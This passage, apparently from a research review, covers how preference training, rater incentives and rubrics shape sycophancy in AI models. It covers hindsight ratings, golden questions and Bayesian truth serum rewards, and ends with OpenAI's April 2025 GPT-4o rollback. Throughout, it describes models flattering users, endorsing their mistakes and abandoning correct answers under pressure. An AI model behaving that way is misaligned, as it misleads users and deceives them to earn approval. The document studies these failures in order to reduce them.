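| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers who rated the chatbots immediately could barely tell them apart. These people only tested finished chatbots, and their ratings weren't used for training. The study therefore shows that hindsight changes human ratings, and that AI ratings made with hindsight train a better chatbot. Nobody has yet shown that human ratings made with hindsight do the same.

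Training the model not to oversell televisions seems to have made it more truthful on other tasks, but it reduced sycophancy only slightly. On one benchmark, a measure of how much replies shift with the user's stated preferences was 0.685 for the original Llama 3 model, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Average accuracy on the same benchmark's tests of made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight.

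For the savings message, a rater would read both replies and then see the account ten years later, holding $1,629 for every $1,000 deposited. The saver who was congratulated expected $2,000, while the one who was corrected has been paying in extra or has moved the date. If the simulation stopped after five years, both accounts could hold about $1,276 per $1,000, and the rater would have little reason to prefer the correction.

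Hindsight would also reveal unwarranted disagreement. If the user correctly says the account will double in 14 years and the model keeps answering 16, the simulated account will double about two years earlier than the model predicted.

The simulator must calculate correctly. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors create no incentive for the chatbot to mislead anyone, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. When they used a small model similar to the chatbot as the simulator, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But a simulator that makes the same mistake as the user will show $2,000 in year ten and reward the wrong reply every time, so a developer should use a calculator wherever one is sufficient.

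A simulation can also keep raters from judging a warning by a single chance outcome. In the earlier example of locked-away emergency savings, raters could see five outcomes at once, including the one with the penalty, and judge the warning against all of them.

### Hiding what the user thinks

The formal models support hiding the evaluator's opinion from the AI model and the user's opinion from the rater. Researchers don't appear to have randomly hidden a user's opinion from people choosing between replies, but they have built versions of the idea for AI systems.

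In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers asked a model each quiz question twice, once by itself and once with a user who says they like a wrong answer. They then trained the model to answer the second version as it had answered the first. The model's own answer without pressure replaces a rater's choice. If the model answers 14.2 years when nobody has expressed an opinion, it is trained to give the same answer to a saver who expects ten.

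Training a model to answer consistently works badly if its first answer is wrong, because the model learns to repeat the mistake. The model could also learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, because the users in the training questions always favoured a wrong answer. Adding users who suggest the right answer would remove that shortcut.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies the same idea to grading. The researchers first had an AI grader look for signs of sycophancy such as praise, but praise may be deserved. They borrowed a better test from discrimination law, which is whether an otherwise identical candidate of the other sex would have been treated the same. The grader removes the details that reveal the user's stance, gets a new reply to the edited message, and checks whether the model's substantive judgement has changed.

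Deciding what to remove is the difficult part. The grader has to delete "I'm sure it'll be ten years" but keep "I'm also paying in $30 a year", because the payment changes the answer.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes another comparison, for personal disputes. Each model judged a post as the work of an unspecified person, then received the same post as a message from the user. If the model criticises the poster in the first case and endorses them in the second, it has changed its verdict because the poster is the user. Comparing only the verdicts leaves the model free to be gentler with the user.

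The saver's views would be harder to hide from human raters. Hiding the saver's message won't help much if a reply begins by congratulating the saver on a plan to double their money in ten years. A developer would have to remove such phrases, which would also remove the tone that raters are supposed to judge. It may be more practical to let raters see everything but ask them for their own answer first.

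### Evidence before preference

Raters who answer first still need a way to find the answer. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) tests two ways to help people judge whether news items were misleading. One group had to search for evidence before answering any questions, then paste in their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. Another group reviewed links the first group had found and picked the best. Searching for or reviewing evidence improved people's judgements and reduced partisan bias.

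Although news items differ from AI replies, partisan bias is closely related to the problem here because it leads people to accept a claim based on whose side it favours. The second arrangement looks especially practical for rating replies. One rater could find a compound-interest calculator, and others could use it without repeating the search. Raters could also say they lacked enough information, which the usual choice between two replies doesn't allow.

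The researchers asked separately how important each topic was because they worried that some raters would otherwise let a trivial topic affect their judgement of whether the item was misleading. Preference data mix far more than two questions, and accuracy can get lost. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of people marked specific errors in AI replies and another scored their overall quality. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and to unfaithfulness, which usually means straying from the source material.

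The same study found preliminary evidence that training on overall scores makes a model disproportionately more assertive. Such a model might confidently endorse a saver's figure when it is wrong, or confidently object when it is right.

Asking for several ratings may help if raters can judge each quality separately. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators rated qualities such as correctness and verbosity alongside their preferences, and were told to focus on the substance of each reply. When a language model classified the annotators' written reasons, 90.1% mentioned factors related to those qualities, 5.9% mentioned style and only 1.4% mentioned factors such as matching the user's views. The researchers take this as a sign that the guidance worked. But they had no comparison group without the guidance, and people who choose a reply because it agrees with the user seldom give that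 as their reason.

A rater who dislikes a correction might also mark it down for accuracy. The interface could reduce this by collecting the accuracy rating first and then locking it. An AI judge in *FIGS* (2026) works somewhat like this. Separate prompts cover sycophancy and the test's other measure, so that a kind reply doesn't lose marks just for being kind. After the judge gives a score, a second prompt has it identify the rule that applies, but it can't change the score.

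The sycophancy prompt tells the judge to examine every sentence the user could copy or act on, and to check whether any favours the user's view more than the conversation supports. This is useful when the saver wants a cheerful message to send to their partner, because a charming draft that repeats the ten-year figure would fail, however politely the assistant behaved in the rest of the chat. But *FIGS* tests finished models, and it seems to be an open question whether locking an accuracy rating changes which reply human raters then prefer.

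#### Asking raters where their judgement comes from

Evidence can't settle whether the saver should pay down a mortgage first, because that is a judgement of value. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested "reflexive annotating" for such judgements in *Label from Somewhere*. They asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts, then to name the parts of their background that seemed relevant, highlight the words that had influenced them and explain the connection.

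The workers' answers, and later interviews with five of them, suggest that the exercise slowed them down, made them consider other people's perspectives and sometimes changed their minds. Some realised they didn't know enough to judge. The exercise might help a rater who has struggled with debt notice that a warning about the mortgage appeals to them for personal reasons.

The study was exploratory, with no comparison group and no model trained on the results. The exercise was also emotionally demanding because workers had to reveal personal experiences. They spent an average of 32 minutes on a task with two rounds of judgement, which at the study's pay of £9 an hour cost about £4.80 per person, or £2.40 per round. That is far too expensive for every comparison in a large dataset, but perhaps affordable for a few hundred contested ones.

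### Rubrics that reward support

When an AI model does the rating, the developer can change its instructions completely and see how this affects the model trained on its ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. For each value, another AI model wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that prioritised its opposite.

Some of these rubrics encouraged sycophancy, although the request for them never mentioned it. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under either rubric, a reply would lose marks for telling the saver about the 14 years.

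The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model separately under each of the 40 rubrics, then measured how often each version agreed inappropriately.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

The gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points and was positive for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after ten training steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped at 1,000.

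Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for those most likely to cause trouble. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The 2.95 points therefore show that a rubric can teach sycophancy, but they don't measure how much ordinary rubrics teach it.

Suppressing a value lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral rubric, and the rubric that rewarded the opposite of empathy didn't lower it at all. So making a judge colder looks like a poor way to get more corrections. It may be better to define supportiveness by whether the reply helps the user reach their goal, since a wrong date doesn't help a saver who needs the money in ten years. Human raters whose instructions say "supportive" could use the same definition.

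### Warm examples and less accurate models

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a larger effect without a rubric or preference data. They took 3,667 AI replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites.

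On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap widened to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness without stating a wrong belief. A warm model might be especially unlikely to correct someone who says they've been feeling low about money and wrongly expects it to double in ten years.

The warm models' shorter replies explained little of the 7.4-point gap, since allowing for length reduced it only to about 7.0. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations performed about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

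The training examples were meant to contain no new errors, and the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals to check. If those 50 are representative, the models learned to make mistakes from replies that were warm and accurate. Raters who always chose the warmest of the accurate replies might likewise make a model more willing to endorse errors, but nobody has tested that with preference data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement and rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, though they say it's still unclear whether either method would preserve both qualities.

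The warmth study also raises the question of how much changing preference collection can achieve. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On three tests, the models' sycophancy before preference training was already at least 92% of its level afterward. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

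Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause, contrary to what most of the specialists surveyed earlier believed. In one model, preference training reduced a measure of how often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from 50.9% to 45.1%. These findings come from small models and from preference data that weren't designed to reward correction, so they don't show how large an effect preference training could have.

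A developer who improves only the raters' instructions may be trying to undo habits that the model learned from the example answers it was trained on. The people who write or select those examples need the same guidance as the raters. If an example answer congratulates a saver on a plan with a wrong date, the model learns to reply that way before any rater compares that reply with another.

### When training against agreement goes too far

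Any of these changes could also teach a model to distrust users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. It found that simply training a model to be sceptical of users can make it reject true information.

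The paper's method rewards the model for how it reasons as well as for its answer. Models trained this way accepted the user's correct suggestions 64.8% to 79.6% of the time, depending on the model. On Llama 2, just prompting the model to reason step by step made it accept correct suggestions slightly more often than the paper's method did (75.2% against 72.1%), but left it poor at resisting wrong ones.

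In Buchan's experiment, doubling the strength of the intervention cut indiscriminate agreement from 33% to 9%, but also cut agreement with established facts from 78% to 72%, even though the model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of agreement. A reward for disagreement would also discourage agreement with correct statements if it didn't depend on whether the user was mistaken.

*Room to Reconsider* recommends checking whether a model's good changes of mind outweigh its bad ones before calling pushback harmful. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then challenges every answer. If the model abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it loses eight and gains ten, ending with 82. If training halved both rates, it would lose four and gain five, ending with 81. Someone who measured only how often the model abandons right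 answers would see a large improvement, even though the model ends with one fewer right answer than it did before the training.

The judge-rubric experiment needs a similar check because its test claims came from SycoDrift, which has no plainly valid claims. Giving all 40 models the correct 14-year message, along with a few hundred other true claims, would show whether the one-point improvement under suppressed rubrics came from better judgement or just more disagreement.

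## Incentive schemes for raters and models

Clear instructions and an on-screen calculator help only if raters use them. Developers encourage care partly through pay, which often depends on a check of the rater's work. Most comparisons have no official answer, so the check is often whether the rater agrees with someone else. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes checking by experts as the industry's main method. Companies also measure how often raters agree with one another, or slip in items with known answers.

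### Paying raters to agree

Suppose five raters compare the two replies to the saver who expects money at 5% to double in ten years. Four choose the congratulations, and the fifth does the calculation and chooses the correction. If the developer pays a bonus for matching the majority, only the four raters who chose wrongly receive it.

She could have predicted this. If she expects each of the other raters to choose the correction 20% of the time, choosing it herself would put her in the majority only 18% of the time. Choosing the congratulations would put her in the majority 97% of the time, and she wouldn't have to do the sum. If she switches to the congratulations, agreement between pairs of raters rises from 60% to 100%, so the data look better even though they no longer include a correct judgement.

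The same bonus works well when most raters can find the answer. If each of the others would choose the correction 80% of the time, she would get the bonus 97% of the time by choosing it too. This may help explain why a penalty for disagreement did well in an experiment on online workers by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes their finding that it was one of the two incentives that clearly worked best. The other was the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to predict one another's answers as well as give their own.

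Comparing raters with an expert avoids the majority's mistakes but can turn them into yes men. It also works poorly for matters of preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that a rater either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. If careful people split 60 to 40 over a pair, a careful rater will match a careful expert 52% of the time and a coin flipper 50%. The developer would have to check thousands of such pairs to tell the two raters apart.

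The paper proposes checking whether raters make the same choice when they see the same pair again. A rater who flips a coin would do so only half the time, while one with a firm view nearly always would. This check allows unpopular opinions, so the rater who did the sum would pass, but so would the other four if they were sure of their mistake.

### A bias that every rater shares

Agreement checks find raters who differ from the rest, so they miss a bias that all raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work might cause such a bias, because raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that validate the user immediately and unconditionally.

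In the model, strain affects a fraction f of judgements and raises the chance of choosing the validating reply in those judgements by δ, so the overall share of validating choices rises by f × δ. In one illustration, strain affects 20% of judgements and adds 15 percentage points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. Hiring more raters would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it back to 50%.

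A large workforce also provides less information than its size suggests if people who share working conditions make similar judgements. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less certain, but the bias would remain even if every rater judged independently.

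In the earlier example, if the validating reply also endorsed the user's mistake, optimising at strength 5 would raise agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 44%.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit but don't show that strain has biased any dataset. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people choosing between replies. Their audit checks whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test is whether the preference for validation grows with exposure, but only the companies have the records to run it.

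### Golden questions

To catch a mistake that the raters share, a developer needs some answers that don't come from them. Golden questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the ordinary work, provide these. They serve the same purpose as the fresh measurement in the three-signal example.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model golden questions as part of a contract between a company and an annotator. The company can't see how carefully the annotator works, so it pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test on n golden questions. The annotator chooses how much care to take, weighing the effort against the better chance of a bonus. The company tries to set the wage, bonus and pass mark so that the annotator chooses the level of care it wants.

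Annotators who can pass a test comfortably have a reason to take less care, until they only just pass. Liu and colleagues show that uncertainty about who earns the bonus therefore shrinks slowly as the test gets longer, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n test items. If each annotator's care were fixed, a longer test would soon identify the careful ones almost perfectly.

Paying in proportion to the score may work better, because each extra correct answer then increases the pay. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checks. At the paper's rates, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to a quarter of its original size under proportional pay, but only to about 42% under a pass-or-fail bonus. These rates hold for large numbers of checks, so they don't show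 which contract is better for a short test.

#### Choosing the questions and testing them

A good golden question looks like the ordinary items and has an answer known with certainty. To find such questions, Liu and colleagues select the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts could then filter them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time.

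This method could backfire when the aim is to reward disagreement. A reward model that has learned to favour agreement may be very confident that the congratulations are better. If a golden question uses that choice as the correct answer, raters who did the sum will miss the bonus. A calculator or a subject expert should therefore supply the answers.

The researchers tested golden questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each annotator judged which reply was safer in nine comparisons and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting two golden questions right. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular reply. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

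| Golden questions | Annotators who got both right | Annotators who missed at least one | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Said which reply to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones somewhat better. But the gaps differ by only about four points, less than a third of one question per person, so the difference could easily be chance. Two questions are also a weak test, since someone flipping a coin would get both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using at least a few tens of questions.

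All annotators could earn the same bonus, so the experiment shows how well golden questions identify accurate annotators but not whether they make annotators more careful. The annotators judged safety, not whether a reply should correct a user.

#### Pairing a false claim with a true one

Golden questions about disagreement should come in pairs, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. For example, savings take about 14 years to double at 5% interest and almost exactly ten at 7.2%. A user at each rate can write that their money will double in ten years, and each can get one reply that confirms this and one that says 14 years. The table shows how often raters with different habits would choose the better reply.

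| Rater's habit | User is wrong | User is right | Both items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses agreement | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always chooses contradiction | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Does the sum | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging the two columns would hide the type of error, because the first three habits all average 50%. The developer should record the two scores separately and reward only complete pairs. A coin flipper would complete four pairs in a row about 0.4% of the time.

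The item with the true correction and the item with the false one should appear far apart. Both corrections should be equally polished, or raters could pass by judging style. Nobody seems to have tested such pairs on people who rate AI replies.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

Golden questions can't cover judgments that have no certain answer, such as whether the saver should pay down a mortgage first. Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers in such cases. The methods use a person's own reaction as evidence of how others will react.

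Suppose raters find 20% of replies needlessly harsh, and when one rater finds a reply harsh, a second agrees 40% of the time. A rater paid only for matching a colleague earns the most by calling every reply fine, since even a reply that seems harsh to them has a 60% chance of seeming fine to the colleague.

A developer can remove this temptation by awarding more points for a match on a rarer answer. For example, a match could earn one point divided by the answer's usual share, which is 5 points for "harsh" and 1.25 for "fine". A rater who finds a reply harsh now expects 2 points for saying so and 0.75 for calling it fine. A rater who finds it fine expects a colleague to call it harsh only 15% of the time, so they expect 1.06 points for "fine" and 0.75 for "harsh". In both cases, the rater expects more points for answering honestly. The Peer Truth Serum method uses this kind of rule.

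The Bayesian truth serum doesn't need to know the usual shares. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The first part of the score, the information score, is

ln(actual share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. It is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

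Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies to the saver. The 30 who choose the correction each predict that 40% of raters will choose it, and the 70 who choose the congratulations each predict that 15% will choose the correction.

| | Chose the correction | Chose the congratulations |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Average predicted share | 20.1% | 76.6% |
| Information score | +0.40 | −0.09 |
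| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.38 | −0.16 |

A majority bonus would pay the 70 people in the majority, but the Bayesian truth serum pays the 30 in the minority because their answer is more common than people predicted. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people do, which is true here. Each person should therefore expect others to underestimate how common their honest answer is.

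However, a surprisingly common answer isn't necessarily true. A misconception more widespread than people realised would also score well. The truth serum could still penalise a rater who notices something almost everyone else misses. If only five raters in 100 did the sum and the average prediction was 10%, those five would get an information score of −0.69.

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on thousands of people. In one experiment, participants flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of the reported flips with ordinary pay and 47% with the truth serum, which closed more than half of the gap to the 50% expected from honest reports. The truth serum also produced more honest reports in a similar experiment with dice.

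The participants never learned how the score worked. They read that an algorithm could detect truth-telling and that the top third of scorers would earn 50 cents, ten times the maximum they could earn by reporting only heads. Fear of being caught may therefore have mattered more than the scoring formula. The experiment tested whether people would report something they had just seen, which is easier than noticing an error in someone's savings plan.

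### Using the same idea to train models

The respondents can also be AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer. If the estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the second model scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The researchers prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs. When their priors differ, honesty can still be approximately an equilibrium if the group is large and varied.

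They also used the new reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The experiment did not test whether a model would correct a user.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the Bayesian truth serum directly to sycophancy. The model receives a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion and writes 64 replies, each giving an answer and predicting what percentage of people would say "true". The truth serum scores the replies against one another, without anyone supplying the correct answers, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

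#### Separating belief from agreement

The method treats the 64 replies as if they came from 64 people, each with a private opinion drawn from the model's underlying belief. It also assumes that each opinion carries some information about the others.

The most important assumption is that sycophancy is separate from belief. A reply repeats the user's view with probability λ, regardless of the model's belief, and otherwise reports that belief. Suppose that, without pressure, 20% of the model's replies state that savings at 5% interest double in ten years. If the user claims they do and λ is 25%, the share of replies that agree is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40%.

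The researchers support this assumption with replies in which the model reasons to one answer and then gives the opposite on the last line. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that the user's opinion may also change the reasoning. If the saver's confidence has persuaded the model, its replies report what it believes, and the truth serum has no separate honest answer to reward.

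The assumption also excludes cases where a user gives the AI system a good reason to change its answer. A user's note about compound interest, for example, should change the system's belief, but under this assumption the user's stated view can only add pressure to agree.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest replies in a large enough group score higher on average than sycophantic ones. They don't prove that training will reduce λ. The proof also requires the replies to predict the group's answers well. If every reply predicts 20% agreement when 40% agree, agreement is more common than predicted and scores +0.69, while the honest answer scores −0.29. Training would then reward sycophancy until the predictions became accurate. The researchers expected this temporary rise in sycophancy, and it appeared in four of their five truth-serum runs on the true-or-false questions.

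#### Results

The main test used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 100 questions it hadn't seen in training. Adding a user's opinion changed its answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when users gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without one fell by two percentage points. The table compares several rewards on the same model.

| Reward | Change in answer flips (points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (points) |
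|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 | −13 |

The full truth serum reduced flips about as much as training on correct answers did. But the prediction score alone worked nearly as well, even though it doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives. The theory can't explain this, so the full method's success isn't strong evidence for the theory.

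The robust version has a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, but it failed to reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that higher rewards for rarer answers reduce sycophancy, since both successful truth serums give them and the robust version doesn't. They also point out that the robust version's scores are noisier, which could explain the failure too.

The method helped other models much less. On the true-or-false questions, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models changed their answers slightly more often after training, by 0.7 to 3 points. A Phi model improved, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of it to keep. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three. Each result comes from a single training run.

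When correct answers are available, ordinary training on examples is a better choice. One such method reduced flips by 23 points and raised accuracy under pressure by 22, with about one-eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is more useful when labels are scarce, but the evidence so far comes from questions with known answers and two possible replies. It doesn't show whether a model would point out an error that nobody had asked about.

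#### When the reward fails

Like consistency training, the truth serum rewards what the model already believes, even when that is wrong. If all 64 replies agree with the user and predict unanimous agreement, they all score zero and provide no training signal. If every reply stated the opposite of what the model believes, the group would earn as much as an honest one. The method therefore depends on the model being mostly honest at the start.

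A low flip rate can also mislead. With only the information score, the model gave the same answer to almost every prompt. It hardly ever flipped on prompts in the training format, but its accuracy was close to 50%. The flip rate combines good and bad changes of answer, which testers should count separately.

Of these schemes, only the truth serum and its variants have been tested on agreement with a user, and only as rewards for small models. Experiments on human raters measured honesty or the general quality of their answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether any form of pay makes raters more likely to choose a warranted correction.

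A developer could test whether a bonus for answering paired golden questions correctly improves ratings by randomly assigning raters to that bonus, a bonus for agreeing with the majority, or flat pay. All three groups would then judge the same new comparisons, and the user would be mistaken in half of them. If the paired bonus worked, its group would choose more of the true corrections than the flat-pay group, without choosing more of the false ones.

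## Sycophancy in deployed assistants since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, making this an unusually well-documented case of users' ratings contributing to sycophancy in a commercial product.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

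OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

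A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.30 above agreeing replies, the thumbs signal scores agreeing replies 0.50 above corrections, and the final reward is a weighted average of the two. Corrections earn a higher reward as long as the thumbs signal makes up less than three-eighths of the total. If the model starts by agreeing with 30% of mistaken users, as in the earlier example, training at strength 5 without the thumbs signal would cut that rate to 9%. The rate would be 21% if thumbs made up a quarter of the reward, and 41% if they made up half. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

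Thumbs ratings also give a developer less information than a comparison does, because the user sees only one reply. If an assistant warmly congratulates a saver who mistakenly plans to double their money in ten years at 5%, the saver may click thumbs-up and won't discover the mistake for a decade. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback of this kind. It describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training, while the second account describes them as an additional signal, so it's unclear how heavily the company had relied on them before.

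The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who judge replies to their own claims but doesn't test it, because nobody trained a second version of the model on other people's ratings of the same replies.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.

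The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. A favourable result was therefore likely whether the replies had become more useful or only more agreeable. Paying raters to match the majority has the same flaw, because in both cases the check has the bias it is meant to detect.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, a risk the company had been discussing for a while, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

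These testers spoke up, but their concerns had little impact. A tester who saw favourable ratings outweigh a vague concern might learn the rule, familiar from workplace research, against speaking up without solid data. But testers may also have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened, so this one case can't establish how much weight such warnings deserve.

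By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer some users an optional early trial. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative, such as a tester's unease, and the A/B results look good.

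Another promise, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, may help less, because a sycophantic assistant could keep users satisfied for a long time. Our saver could be satisfied for nine years, and in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood.

### How current assistants respond to pushback

Newer models still give way to users who are wrong. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, includes a test of 15 models. The researchers challenged the models' correct climate answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by presenting fabricated evidence. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that every model gave way and that some could be pushed into denying that carbon dioxide is the main driver of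 climate change.

Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under pressure. Without pressure, the best models scored 88 to 96% on textbook-style questions. A model that started in that range would still be right more than half the time after such a fall, so "every model gave way" doesn't imply that the models abandoned every answer.

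Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement, when the user had offered no evidence. Because the researchers challenged correct answers, this result doesn't show whether the same models would have accepted a correction when they were wrong.

A study from the previous month, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), found that models held much more firmly to facts. It covers 103,939 replies from eight models, which faced 13 kinds of pressure in four-turn conversations. The models conceded "anchored" facts only 1.3% of the time. They adopted wrong answers to logic puzzles more often when refuting those answers took more clues. Task type explained far more of the variation than model family did, and the user's tactics explained almost none.

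Most concessions on the hard puzzles came from models that couldn't reliably solve them, so much of the apparent flattery may be ignorance. Better instructions for raters wouldn't teach a model to solve a puzzle, but more reasoning apparently helped. When two of the models used maximum reasoning, the rates at which they adopted wrong answers to the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

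The same models endorsed users' personal choices in 77.0% of conversations. Many of those choices may have deserved endorsement, so the figure isn't an error rate, but it suggests that developers should look for sycophancy in how models respond to personal decisions. A current model can easily calculate that savings take about 14 years to double at 5%, and would probably keep that answer if a user disagreed. But if the user says they are quitting their job because their savings will double in ten years, the model might correct the date and still praise the decision.

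The 1.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the climate results, because the role of carbon dioxide is extremely well established. The two studies used different questions, kinds of pressure and ways of counting. Running the climate questions through both procedures would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

#### A possible role for training

*SPINE* (2026) found that models under sustained pressure resisted unethical requests better than false factual premises. Training may help explain the difference. The paper attributes it to harmlessness training, which explicitly penalises endorsing stereotypes, whereas no equivalent objective teaches a model to keep a correct factual claim when a user persists.

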